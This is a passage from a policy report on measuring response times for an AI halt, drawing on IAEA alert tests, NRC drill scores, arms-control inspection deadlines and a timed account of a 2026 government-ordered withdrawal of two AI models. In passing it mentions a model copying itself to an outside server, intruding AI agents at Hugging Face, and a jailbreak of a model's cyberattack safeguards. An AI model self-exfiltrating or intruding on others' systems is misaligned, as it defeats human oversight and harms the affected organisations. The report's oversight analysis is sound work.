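The second interval corresponds more closely to notification time in an AI halt, but it is less reliable. The IAEA can time the reply itself, but it has to rely on the warning point to report when it reached the authority.

### Nights, time zones and advance notice

A prompt reply is stronger evidence of readiness if the alert arrives outside working hours. An office staffed only for a 40-hour working week is open 24% of the time, so it would promptly answer about a quarter of alerts sent at random times, but every alert sent on a weekday morning, local time. An alert sent to all countries at once reaches them at different local times. Ten in the morning on a winter weekday in Vienna is four in the morning in Washington, six in the evening in Tokyo and ten at night in Wellington.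 A single test could therefore make Austria look more dependable than New Zealand only because of the hour. Comparing countries fairly would take several tests at different hours, with the local time of each recorded.

A government that knows the date of a test can put its best officer on duty. An announced test still finds wrong telephone numbers and broken links, but only an unannounced test shows how the contact point responds on an ordinary night.

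The ConvEx-2 exercises test more of the system, and governments often know about them beforehand. The IAEA went ahead with a ConvEx-2b exercise planned for 24–26 March 2020, although the pandemic had sent many of the participants home to work. Seventeen countries started the exercise by playing the victims of an emergency and asking for help through the IAEA, which passed the requests on. Another 18 countries and two weather centres worked out what they could offer, and the IAEA then drew up plans for the two sides to agree and sign. The exercise probably tested remote working better than any scenario written in advance could have. But the 35 countries were volunteers and expected a message that week, so their results are weak evidence of how other members would respond at night.

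| Exercise | What participants practise | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ConvEx-2a | Passing an alert from the warning point to the competent authority (as suggested in 2001) | – |
| ConvEx-2b | Asking for and offering help | March 2020, 35 countries |
| ConvEx-2d | Assessing a nuclear security event | November 2024, with Chile |
| ConvEx-2e | Assessing an accident and predicting its course | Four in 2024–25, with South Korea, Malawi, the United States and Slovenia |
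| ConvEx-2f | Coordinating public statements between international organisations | October 2024, ten organisations |
| ConvEx-2g | Informing the public | February 2025, 28 countries |

Above these sits ConvEx-3, a full-scale exercise that runs day and night.

### What the IAEA has published about the results

The earliest results look poor. At the 2001 meeting, an IAEA official presented the results of communication tests, and the participants "expressed concern at the results with some contact points". They also found several errors in the contact list the IAEA had distributed and noted that the details changed often. JINEX-1, a larger exercise around that time, involved 86 contact points in 55 states. The IAEA sent about 20 messages during it, with some delays. The meeting report doesn't include the number of contact points that failed to answer the communication tests or how long the others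 took.

The authorities at the meeting agreed to work with the IAEA to correct the problem, but only 58 of the treaty's 83 parties attended. The governments that don't answer test alerts may well be the ones that don't attend the meetings in Vienna. Attendance has since grown, and representatives of 113 countries came to the twelfth meeting in 2024, according to the IAEA.

The second meeting adopted a proposal to strengthen the drills. It also asked for a quicker way to share lessons than formal publication (IAEA, *Report of the Second Meeting*, 2003). By 2020 the IAEA was posting exercise results and its own evaluation on USIE, where governments and international organisations can read them but the public can't.

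The IAEA's public report for July 2024 to June 2025 says that the agency regularly tested the emergency channels, evaluated the tests and shared the analysis. It counts 13 ConvEx exercises, more than 28 exercises that used the USIE exercise site, and 35 real events that governments reported through USIE. It gives no response rates or times, and the number of exercises doesn't show whether anyone answered the alerts.

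The same report contains a capacity measure much like the preparedness scores that 7-1-7 was meant to supplement. Governments use an online system to assess their own emergency arrangements against the IAEA's safety requirements, and the number of published modules rose from 2,119 in 2024 to 2,159 in 2025. This count reflects completed paperwork, and a country could fill in every module without having anyone on duty at its emergency contact point at night.

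Restricted results may be enough for repairs, since the IAEA can privately tell a government that its fax number is wrong. But outsiders need numbers to judge whether the warning system has improved since 2001, and the IAEA's 2001 and 2025 reports don't include them. Outsiders could work out how much the missing dates in Thailand's 7-1-7 data mattered, but they can't do the same for a test whose results appear only on a secure website. The US nuclear regulator, by contrast, publishes a score for timed drills at each power plant.

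The IAEA has a good reason to keep its list of contact points from the public, which is that the lines must stay free for emergencies. That reason doesn't justify withholding a worldwide response rate, which would reveal no telephone numbers. Publishing results for named countries is harder to justify, because they could show an attacker which governments are slow to answer, and an embarrassed government might stop taking part in exercises that it joins voluntarily. Publishing totals by region and local hour would largely avoid both problems.

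The totals would have to count silence properly. A useful figure is

R(t) = contact points that replied within t minutes ÷ all contact points that should have received the alert.

Suppose the IAEA alerts 100 contact points. Sixty reply within 15 minutes, 20 reply one to two hours after the alert, and 20 never reply. The share of all contact points that reply within 15 minutes, R(15), is 60%, and R(120) is only 80%, even though the median time among the replies is under 15 minutes. The denominator should include contact points with wrong details, because a real warning would also fail to reach them.

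### What a prompt reply shows

A prompt reply at three in the morning shows that the contact address was right, the equipment worked and someone was there. According to evidence at the 2001 meeting, responses to past emergencies were considerably delayed when some states requested help without following the proper route to the IAEA's emergency centre.

As with halts, a few successes are weak evidence of reliability, and a country may get few tests. The IAEA's 2025 report identifies nine of its 13 exercises as ConvEx-2 or ConvEx-3, so at most four could have been ConvEx-1 tests. If a contact point answers four independent tests in a row, that rules out only failure rates above 53%, at the same 95% confidence level. Answering every test for five years, at four tests a year, would lower that limit to 14%.

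AI regulators could test contact points more often than the IAEA does, because there are far fewer frontier developers than countries. A weekly call at a random hour to each developer's duty officer would bring the upper limit on the miss rate down to about 6% after a year without a miss. Developers might then automate the reply, and the test would measure only whether the software was running. One remedy, based on the 2001 suggestion for ConvEx-2a, is to require the duty officer to reach the person who can stop the training run or take down the model, and to have that person reply directly. Even a perfect contact list would not have helped Hugging Face in July 2026 until someone worked out that the intruding agents came from OpenAI.

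The ConvEx-1 test, as the IAEA describes it, also differs from the treaty's main duty. The contact point has to receive and acknowledge a message, whereas a state that has had an accident must write and send one. The 35 real events on USIE show that governments do send such messages. These events would be better evidence of timeliness if the IAEA published the delay between each event and its report. Even then, the data would omit events that governments did not report, just as the 7-1-7 data omit undetected outbreaks.

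A fast message can also be wrong. The ConvEx-2e exercises on assessing an accident address this most directly, and the February 2025 exercise tested how well officials cope with false information from others. It simulated an accident at the Tihange power plant in Belgium and fed participants invented reports of radiation levels, cover-ups and fake photographs. In eight hours they published more than 90 press statements and over 300 social media posts. Those totals measure how much the participants published. Measuring accuracy would require comparing each statement with what the organisers had decided was true at that moment in the scenario.

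A reply to a test alert cannot show that a government would choose to report a real accident. In the ConvEx-1 test, the IAEA has already decided that there is something to report, and the government loses nothing by answering. After a real accident, officials have to admit a failure to their neighbours, possibly before they understand it themselves. The Soviet Union had people on duty and working telephones in April 1986 and might well have passed a contact test that month, but it did not promptly notify other countries of the Chernobyl accident.

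## The US nuclear regulator's score for timed drills

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, scores plant staff on recognising emergencies and sending correct warnings. This is harder than an IAEA contact test, in which the agency writes the warning and a government only has to acknowledge it. The NRC's Drill/Exercise Performance indicator is the percentage of recognition and warning tasks that staff completed correctly and on time over the past two years. Real emergencies count, but they are so rare that nearly all the data come from drills. The NRC has used the indicator since 2000 and posts plants' results on its website every quarter.

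The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, worked out the detailed rules with the NRC. NEI's *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013) applied to data through the end of 2024. A new edition replaced it in January 2025. The new edition kept the same formula and pass marks but incorporated several rulings listed in the NRC's *Archived FAQs*, including one on automated notifications and one on emergencies that a plant declares and later retracts.

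### Four tasks, fifteen minutes each

Every plant has a list of emergency action levels, which are conditions agreed in advance, such as a radiation reading above a set value. Each one corresponds to a class of emergency. The NRC scores four tasks:

1. Classify the emergency within 15 minutes of the moment when the available readings reach an action level.
2. Begin notifying state and local authorities within 15 minutes of classifying it.
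3. In the most serious emergencies, recommend how to protect the public, for example by evacuation, within 15 minutes of having the necessary data.
4. Begin notifying the authorities of that recommendation within 15 minutes of making it.

A notification is on time if staff reach the first agency on their list within the limit. A crew can therefore pass both tasks even if half an hour goes by between the first alarming reading and the first call. Some states have agreed to a longer notification limit, such as an hour, and plants there use it instead.

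The first clock starts when the reading is available to the operators, whether or not anyone notices it. If they overlook it, they fail the task. Under the nuclear notification treaty, by contrast, a government decides for itself when it has an accident to report. NEI also warns operators not to treat the 15 minutes as a grace period to fix the plant and avoid a declaration. An AI developer and its regulator could agree beforehand which observations start the clock, such as a model copying itself to an outside server. Their list would probably have more gaps than the nuclear one, because engineers understand how reactors fail much better than anyone understands how frontier models might.

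### A fast wrong answer fails

Staff must classify the emergency as the plant's plan prescribes. Declaring an emergency when no action level has been reached counts as a failure, so staff can't protect their score by declaring one whenever they are in doubt.

The notification form must give the class of emergency, the action level, a description of the event, the wind speed and direction, the areas and population that may be affected, and whether radioactive material is escaping. It must also say whether the event is real or a drill. Under the 2013 rules, one wrong entry normally fails the whole notification, although a small error in the wind data doesn't count if it wouldn't change the advice to the public.

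Other rules make the score harder to manipulate. The operator has to identify in advance which drills will count and can't remove a result because the crew did badly. If the person running the drill prompts someone towards the right answer, that task counts as a failure.

Other rules are more lenient. A wrong classification counts as only one failure, even though the notification and the advice to the public both depend on it. Staff may also call an evaluator playing a state official, so a good score doesn't show that anyone at the state's duty desk would answer, which a contact test like the IAEA's would check.

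### The formula, with an example

The score is

100 × (tasks performed on time and accurately ÷ all opportunities to perform them),

with both numbers added up over the previous eight quarters. A score of 90% or more is Green, and the operator corrects its own mistakes under routine inspection. A score below 90% is White and brings closer oversight, while one below 70% is Yellow and gets the NRC involved in the corrections. There is no Red band, because the NRC thinks that only an inspection can justify so serious a judgement.

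Suppose a plant has this record over two years:

| Task | Opportunities | On time and accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the emergency | 50 | 46 |
| Notify authorities of the class | 50 | 47 |
| Recommend protective action | 10 | 5 |
| Notify authorities of the recommendation | 10 | 8 |
| Total | 120 | 106 |

The score is 106 ÷ 120, or 88.3%, which is White. If the plant adds simulator sessions in the same period, and its crews get all ten extra classifications and all ten extra notifications right, the score rises to 126 ÷ 140, or exactly 90%. The plant is then Green again, even though its staff still get half of their recommendations to the public wrong.

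NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) records that some NRC staff worried that extra drills would dilute the score. They considered limiting the number that could count, but decided against it because they wanted to encourage more practice. That decision seems right as long as plants practise the tasks they are bad at, which the formula doesn't require.

The NRC originally planned separate scores for classification, notification and recommendations. It combined them because it expected only about 60 opportunities a year at a one-reactor site, too few for three indicators. (The drill schedule it assumed adds up to 52.) The example uses the mix of tasks that the NRC expected, and a plant could get all ten recommendations wrong and everything else right, and still score 92%. The 7-1-7 target avoids this problem by reporting each step separately.

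### Where the 90% came from

The NRC set the pass mark using inspection reports on exercises held between 1994 and 1997. It estimated that the reports covered 1,410 opportunities and found 51 failures, a success rate of 96%. The reports didn't list successes, so the NRC assumed that staff performed a task properly unless an inspector noted a problem. It then subtracted a "standard deviation" of 9.7 percentage points, which gave about 87%, and rounded up to 90%.

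The NRC gives 9.7 as the square root of the success rate. That is not how to calculate a standard deviation, and the NRC concedes that its method may not be rigorous. The usual formula for a success rate p over n independent opportunities is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 1.7 points when p = 0.964 and n = 120. The 90% pass mark is therefore almost four standard deviations below the average, and a plant of average quality would fall below it by chance less than once in a thousand two-year periods. Failures probably cluster in bad drills, which would make the real spread wider. Even so, the pass mark is more lenient than the NRC's reasoning suggests.

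### Staff participation and public alerting

A plant could do well on the drill score by sending the same few people to every exercise. The NRC worried about crews holding repeated "dress rehearsals" before the one performance that counted. A second indicator therefore tracks the share of key emergency staff who took part in a drill, exercise or real event in the past eight quarters. A share below 80% is rated White, and one below 60% is rated Yellow. People whose job includes classifying, notifying or recommending get credit for taking part only if their results also count towards the drill score.

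Some NRC inspectors thought 80% was too lenient to be meaningful. Coaches and evaluators also count as participants, so the indicator may overstate the share of staff whose own decisions have been timed.

Until the end of 2024, a third indicator measured public alerting as the percentage of siren tests that succeeded over the past year. The NRC retired it in January 2025 because it expects local authorities to replace sirens with a national alert system as their main way of warning the public. The replacement indicator covers the plant's own emergency centres and equipment. It counts the times a fault left the plant unable to carry out an important emergency function for more than 168 hours (seven days) with no substitute in place. Shorter outages don't count, however often they happen. One counted failure in a quarter is rated White, and three are rated Yellow.

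None of the three indicators measures how quickly staff arrive when called in. The NRC considered using call-out tests as an indicator but dropped the idea because plants ran the tests too differently and no rule required them.

### Almost everyone passes

*Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), a paper from the NRC's staff to its commissioners, reviewed the results since 2000. The average number of indicators outside the Green band each year was 86% lower in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014. All the indicators outside Green in the later period involved a disturbance in a plant's operation, such as an unplanned shutdown, so no plant's drill score fell below 90% in those ten years. With more than 50 sites reporting every quarter, this amounts to over 2,000 passes in a row, although successive scores share most of their data.

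The NRC's overall ratings are nearly as uniform. According to Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026), 85 of 94 reactors were in the top category for 2024 and the other nine were in the second. For 2025, the NRC reported five reactors in the second category and none lower. One of the five, Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee, had failed to maintain its public address system, which the drill score doesn't cover.

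The scores show a ceiling effect, meaning they bunch so close to the maximum that they barely separate good performers from average ones. When all the scores are between 90% and 100%, every plant gets the same colour. The percentages separate plants only slightly, since the difference between 96% and 98% on 120 opportunities is two or three mistakes.

Plant staff may be very good at these tasks after decades of practice, but the same scores could come from easy scenarios or lenient marking, since operators design and grade most of the drills themselves. The NRC independently evaluates one exercise at each site every two years, and its *Exercise Evaluation* (2026) allots 80 to 85 hours for the job. King reports that inspectors checking the indicators have found very few violations, and that very few of the errors changed a plant's colour. That is decent evidence against misreporting, but it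 doesn't show that the drills are hard enough.

The NRC's commissioners voted on 25 March 2026 for changes that, together with earlier ones, cut routine inspection hours by 38%, according to an NRC fact sheet. In July the NRC ended its separate procedure for verifying indicators and moved that work into other inspections. King justifies the cuts partly by the growing number of Green indicators. The drill score adds little support, because it would be much the same whether crews were excellent or the drills were too easy. King also cites a fall of about 60% in events that could have led to serious accidents, and a halving of emergency shutdowns. Those are better evidence of safety, but they measure how often things go wrong rather than how well staff respond.

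The drill score looks secure for now. The NRC dropped a planned overhaul of all its indicators and decided to review them individually from January 2026. Benney (2026), in *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting*, records that NEI asked in April to eliminate two indicators, neither of which concerns emergency drills.

### A floor rather than a ranking

In the indicator's defence, the NRC meant it to identify plants that can be left to correct their own mistakes, not to rank plants. Under the previous system, inspectors watched one exercise every two years and judged it directly. Now the NRC can state that at a Green plant at least 80% of key staff take part in drills, and that they succeed at least 90% of the time in the most important tasks. The threat of a White rating also gives a plant whose score is falling a reason to hold more drills than regulations require.

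There is some evidence that the floor once worked. When the NRC tried the measure on 1994–1997 data from 70 plants, the plants it identified were generally already known to have deteriorating emergency preparedness. Sullivan, Park and colleagues (2015) proposed a similar approach for the local authorities around nuclear plants, in which regulators would examine plans and training only where an authority couldn't demonstrate adequate performance.

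The defence answers the complaint about ranking, because a minimum standard doesn't need to separate the best plants from the average ones. But neither the defence nor ten years without a failure establishes that 90% is high enough, or that passing a drill predicts a good response to a real accident.

AI halt drills would produce far fewer results than this, at least at first. A simpler rule might suit them better, such as the one in NEI's *Proposed Performance Objectives and Associated Metrics for a Performance-Based EP Program* (2023), a draft for newer reactors. The rule counts how often a plant misses an objective in two years, allowing one miss and treating two as Yellow.

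Regulators could also reduce the ceiling effect by publishing the drill times. A crew that classifies an emergency correctly in three minutes gets the same mark as one that takes fourteen, so a plant's typical time could drift from five minutes to twelve without changing its score. The published times would show the decline before anyone missed the limit. An AI regulator could set a pass mark for halt drills and still require developers to report how many minutes each drill took.

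## Verification deadlines in nuclear and chemical arms control

The American drills end once plant staff have warned the authorities. Some arms-control agreements also set deadlines for a later step, in which outsiders check whether a government is keeping its promises. These deadlines are the nearest existing model for time-to-verify in an AI halt.

### How often the IAEA has to look

The IAEA inspects nuclear material to check that governments haven't diverted it to weapons, and calls these checks safeguards. In its 2001 safeguards glossary, the IAEA bases their timing on the conversion time, the time a government would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. Inspectors are meant to discover a diversion in roughly that time, before the parts are ready.

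| Material | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, as oxides, other compounds or scrap | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, inside irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

The first three rows are "direct-use" material, which can go into a bomb without further enrichment or time in a reactor. Irradiated fuel gets a longer limit because someone would first have to separate the plutonium or uranium from it chemically. The last row is "indirect-use" material. The goals apply to a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, such as 8 kg of plutonium or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235.

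The IAEA's conversion time estimates assume that a government has already built every conversion plant, tested the processes and finished the other bomb components. They leave out the time to move the material and assemble the device. The IAEA kept the same conversion times in the 2022 edition of its Safeguards Glossary.

The goals are looser than the principle behind them. The one-month goal is three or four times as long as it takes to convert plutonium metal, and the other goals match or exceed the slowest estimate for their material. If inspectors visit a plutonium store every 30 days and always notice missing metal, a government that takes some on a random day has a 23% to 33% chance (7/30 to 10/30) of being caught before the weapon parts are ready. A government that knows the schedule can take the metal just after a visit and always finish before the next one.

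Inspections can also miss a diversion. The sampling plans in the 2001 glossary are designed to give a 90% chance of detection at the "high" level and 20% at the "low" level. With a ten-day conversion time, the chance of catching the diversion in time would be 30% at the high level and 7% at the low one. A deadline for checking is therefore of little use without the probability that the check works. In the 2022 edition, targets can combine a required detection probability with a period of time.

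Cost probably explains much of the gap, since weekly visits would need several times as many inspectors. The pessimistic assumptions also leave inspectors some extra time, because few governments would have everything else ready on the day they took the material. The IAEA can set longer goals for countries where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

### Two hours' notice, or a day's

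Inspecting declared sites on time doesn't reveal weapons work done elsewhere. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a large secret weapons programme in Iraq that the IAEA's annual inspections of declared sites had almost entirely missed (Kerr and Nikitin 2017). In 1997 the IAEA's members adopted the model for an Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors access to more places. Such protocols were in force in 141 countries by March 2023, according to the IAEA.

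The agency normally has to give at least 24 hours' notice of these extra visits. The minimum falls to two hours when inspectors already at a nuclear site for a routine inspection or design check ask to see another place there, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021). The notice can be shorter still "in exceptional circumstances," according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*.

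These notice periods limit how long a government has to hide something, but not how long inspectors take to reach a conclusion. A day may be enough to remove documents or small equipment, but probably not to clean away every trace of uranium, which inspectors can look for with environmental samples. Analyzing the samples in a laboratory adds time that the notice period doesn't cover.

### The challenge inspection, hour by hour

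The Chemical Weapons Convention has a much more detailed timetable. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can request a challenge inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW's Director-General must acknowledge the request within an hour. Its Executive Council has 12 hours to stop an inspection it considers frivolous or abusive, which requires a three-quarters majority.

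*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives the main time limits, which run from the inspection team's arrival at the point of entry, usually an airport.

| Latest time | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before arrival | The Director-General tells the government which site the team will inspect |
| Hour 12 | The government starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
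| Hour 24 | The government accepts the requested perimeter or proposes a wider one |
| Hour 36 | The government has brought the team to the perimeter |
| Hour 108 | Talks about the perimeter are over and the government provides access |
| Hour 192 | The inspection ends, if it began at hour 108 and lasted the full 84 hours |

The 108 hours consist of 36 allowed for reaching the site and 72 for negotiating its boundary. If the two sides still disagree, the government's wider boundary becomes the official one, but the government must still give access inside the requested area. Deadlines are shorter for declared sites. At a declared chemical plant, the team must reach the perimeter within 24 hours and get in after a briefing of at most three hours. The longest delay therefore applies to undeclared sites, where a secret programme is most likely to be.

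Once they reach the perimeter, inspectors can use the wait to watch the exits, search departing vehicles within limits, and take air and soil samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide. But the government may have known the location for 24 hours before it has to start recording traffic, and it can keep the log itself for up to another 24 hours. Inspectors also have no right to search people or private cars leaving the site. That may be tolerable when the evidence is something as large as a production line, but a similar rule at a data centre would let someone carry out a model's weights on a small storage device.

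The inspection team must send the Director-General a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to its base. If the government gets the minimum 12 hours' notice of the location and every later step takes as long as allowed, the first report comes 276 hours (eleven and a half days) after that notice, not counting the team's journey home. That is more than twice the often-quoted 108 hours.

### Deadlines that nobody has used

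No country requested a challenge inspection between 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Allegations of chemical attacks in Syria continued after the country joined the OPCW in 2013. Uzumcu (2024), Director-General at the time, recalls that the challenge mechanism should normally have been used but no member was willing to invoke it. The OPCW instead sent missions to Syria and several other countries under improvised arrangements.

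The only evidence about the timetable therefore comes from exercises. In December 2024, 16 people attended a workshop on the procedures, and in May 2025, 13 inspectors practised complex scenarios with live chemical agents in Slovakia. The OPCW concludes in its update that it remained ready. The update lists the courses and the numbers of participants but gives no times, so it does not show whether a team has ever completed the sequence within the limits, even in an exercise.

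The update gives more detail on arrangements that governments should have made in advance. Of the 193 members, 51 had not designated a point of entry by the end of May 2025, and 107 had provided no record of radio frequencies for inspectors to use. Twenty had given no usable information about visas, and another 29 had issued visas valid for a year or less instead of the required two years.

The main time limit runs from the inspectors' arrival, so a government could take a week to issue their visas without breaking any of the limits set in hours. The treaty requires the team to arrive in the minimum time possible but sets no hour limit for the journey. Measuring from the request would expose such delays. The OPCW could do this through no-notice tests that stop short of an inspection, in which it asks a member for visas and flight clearance and times the response.

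### Breakout time and the Iran deal

Breakout time is the time a party would need to go from permitted activity to the forbidden result. In the negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme, it meant the time needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the talks, estimates put it at two or three months. Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) reports that the American negotiators had instructions to extend it to a year and keep it there for a decade or more. The 2015 agreement limited Iran to enriching with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type and to a stock of 300 kg of uranium gas enriched to 3.67%.

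In simplified form, the estimate is

breakout time = set-up time + enrichment work still needed ÷ (number of centrifuges × output of each).

Engineers measure enrichment work in separative work units. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* assumes, based on Iran's record, that each centrifuge does one unit a year, so the 5,060 permitted centrifuges could do 5,060 units a year. By the standard formula, making a significant quantity of 90% enriched uranium from natural uranium takes roughly 5,000 units, which would take those centrifuges about a year. Using the permitted stock of enriched uranium would shorten that time, and set-up would lengthen it.

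Alan Kuperman, a political scientist, accepted that calculation but not the inputs. In the Belfer Center's *Misleading Spin on Centrifuges*, published shortly before the final deal, he reached three months in this way:

1. A bomb might need only 13 kg of weapons-grade uranium instead of 27 kg, which halves twelve months to six.
2. Iran could turn some of its stock of nearly 20% enriched uranium from solid back into gas, which saves a third and leaves four months.
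3. It could reinstall stored centrifuges, starting with 1,000 more efficient ones, which saves another month.

In the Belfer Center's *The Iran Op-Ed's Fatal Flaw*, Graham Allison and Gary Samore had already criticized an earlier version of the argument. They wrote that a country building its first bomb would probably need more material than an expert would, that Iran would have to dilute or export the solid uranium, and that reinstalling centrifuges would take weeks or months and inspectors would notice immediately.

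The final agreement supported Allison and Samore's position on solid uranium, because its 300 kg limit also covered the equivalent in other chemical forms. Kuperman had a better case on the centrifuges. Brookings points out that Iran had installed about 11,000 in two years, which was too slow a pace to reinstall all 13,000 spare machines quickly. But at that pace Iran could reinstall the first 1,000 in a little over two months. If they nearly doubled Iran's capacity, as Kuperman expected, a twelve-month breakout would shrink to about seven months, even without his other two objections. Early detection also does not address the case he had in mind, in which Iran expels the inspectors and races openly for a bomb.

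The output of each centrifuge was also in dispute. Brookings notes that Heinonen and Henderson thought the administration's efficiency figures might be wrong. Centrifuges that worked 50% better than expected would cut breakout time from twelve months to eight. Breakout time depends on several uncertain inputs, so a single figure such as "one year" sounds more exact than it is.

The estimate also assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, although the US government thought it more likely to use covert ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). It excluded the time needed to build the weapon itself, which US intelligence then expected to take about a year and thought Iran could do while producing the fissile material. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) adds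 that breakout time measures capacity, not intent. Iran's breakout time fell from twelve months to between three and six in about a year after it began exceeding the limits in 2019, but there was no sign that its leaders had decided to build a bomb.

Even so, the number was useful in the negotiations. It let them compare very different concessions, such as removing centrifuges and shipping out uranium, in the same unit. It also set a limit for everyone else's response:

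detection time + decision time + time to act < breakout time.

If breakout time is a year and inspectors discover a diversion after a month, eleven months remain for diplomacy or force. By May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency put Iran's breakout time at probably less than a week, so a monthly check on its own could come three weeks too late. An AI halt would need the same comparison between the time it takes to detect a violation and the time it takes to resume or relocate the halted work.

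### Physics, bargaining and refused access

Conversion times depend on chemistry and metallurgy, so they would be much the same whoever negotiated the safeguards. The one-month goal is based on these times but is looser than they imply, probably because of cost. The 108-hour limit for challenge inspections has no comparable basis. The treaty gives no reasons for its timetable, and nothing about nerve agents favors 108 hours over 60. The limit looks like a compromise between governments that wanted inspectors inside quickly and governments with unrelated secrets to protect. For Iran, the negotiators chose a one-year breakout time for political reasons, then used the physics of enrichment to find limits that would produce it.

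Better technology can make a physical estimate wrong until someone recalculates it. US officials said, for example, that returning to the 2015 limits would no longer have restored Iran's full one-year breakout time, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges. A negotiated deadline stays the same until governments renegotiate it, even if the misuse it guards against has become faster.

A government can also meet an access deadline without letting inspectors learn much. Under the chemical treaty's "managed access" rules, it may cover equipment, log off computers, restrict what samples are tested for and limit inspectors to a percentage of the buildings, which the inspectors choose. It must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden parts do not violate the treaty. Inspectors must assess in their report how much access and cooperation they received. This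 requirement is sensible because a visit with full access starting at hour 100 is more useful than one starting at hour 30 in which the machines are covered.

A refused inspection has no response time to record. The IAEA's 2001 glossary lists denied access as a possible anomaly, alongside broken seals and missing material, so a refusal counts as a warning sign but not as proof of diversion. A calculation of average time-to-verify should keep refusals in the record as unfinished cases, because dropping them would make the average look better each time a government denied access. A fair score for emergency contacts likewise has to include those that never reply.

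Iran shows how long verification can remain incomplete. It stopped the extra monitoring required by the nuclear deal in February 2021, and by May 2025 the IAEA could no longer precisely verify its uranium stock, according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*. The agency withdrew its inspectors after American and Israeli airstrikes that June. It estimates that the stock includes 440.9 kg of uranium gas enriched to as much as 60%, which is subject to the one-month detection goal. In October 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described the status of Iran's nuclear programme as unclear.

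## The June 2026 withdrawal of two Anthropic models, timed

Unlike a challenge inspection, a government-ordered withdrawal of frontier AI models has happened once. On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic cut off every customer from both models that night. The two products share an underlying model, but Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted organisations for defensive security work. The order came a day after the White House heard that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak.

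| Interval | Time | How well known |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's warning to the White House until the order | About a day | Days known, hours not; other starting points possible |
| Telephone demand until the order | 4 hours 21 minutes | Start comes from one unnamed Anthropic source |
| Order until customers lost access | About 3½ to 4¾ hours | Start known, end approximate |
| Loss of access until official outside confirmation | – | No published time |
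| Order until the government lifted it | 18 days | Known |
| Order until general access returned | 19 days | Known |

### An order about foreigners that cut off everyone

According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to obtain a licence before exporting either model or transferring it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The letter didn't order Anthropic to switch anything off. US export rules can treat the release of technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export". The order therefore covered foreign residents and Anthropic's foreign employees, but not American users.

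Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that it couldn't reliably verify users' nationality in real time. Herrera and Nolan reported in *The week that changed AI* (2026) that the letter also threatened criminal and civil penalties. A worldwide cut-off required no information about users, so it was the fastest way to comply and the safest for the company.

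A narrow cut-off can be quick if it matches the records a company already keeps. Several weeks earlier, the government had asked Anthropic to end a telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic did so quickly. Anthropic knew which account belonged to that customer, but it didn't know the citizenship of the people using its models. Officials who want a halt to be fast and narrow should find out in advance which categories developers can sort by. A coverage figure would not show that a halt was too broad, because it ignores everyone outside the target who lost access.

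### Where the 90 minutes came from

Several reports say that the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes' notice. That deadline came in a telephone call, hours before the letter. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) attributes the deadline to an Anthropic source, who said that the government called at 1 pm Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The source said that the caller cited a national security threat but gave no details. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, doesn't mention the deadline.

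Officials describe a longer effort to persuade Anthropic. The Politico story *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports three calls in which officials urged Anthropic's Dario Amodei to withdraw the model voluntarily. A syndicated version, *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), quotes a senior White House official who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", and a person close to Anthropic who denied any begging, "just a declared 90 minute deadline".

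If the call came at 1 pm, the deadline passed at 2:30 with both models still running, and the letter arrived almost three hours later. Anthropic did not act on the telephone demand, but it complied with a written order that carried penalties. A government whose emergency plan relies on a voluntary request should allow for the time it will lose if the request fails.

### When the models went off

Anthropic says it received the directive at 5:21 pm. Axios gives the time as about 5:30, and Herrera and Nolan as just after 5, so the start of this interval is known to within a few minutes.

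The time when access ended is less exact. IsDown, a website that copies companies' service notices, reproduces Anthropic's announcement in *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). The timestamp is 00:50 UTC on 13 June, which was 8:50 pm in Washington, 3 hours and 29 minutes after the letter. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, posted a notice at 9:26 pm. According to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), AWS told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. Axios reports that users had lost access to Fable by about 10 pm.

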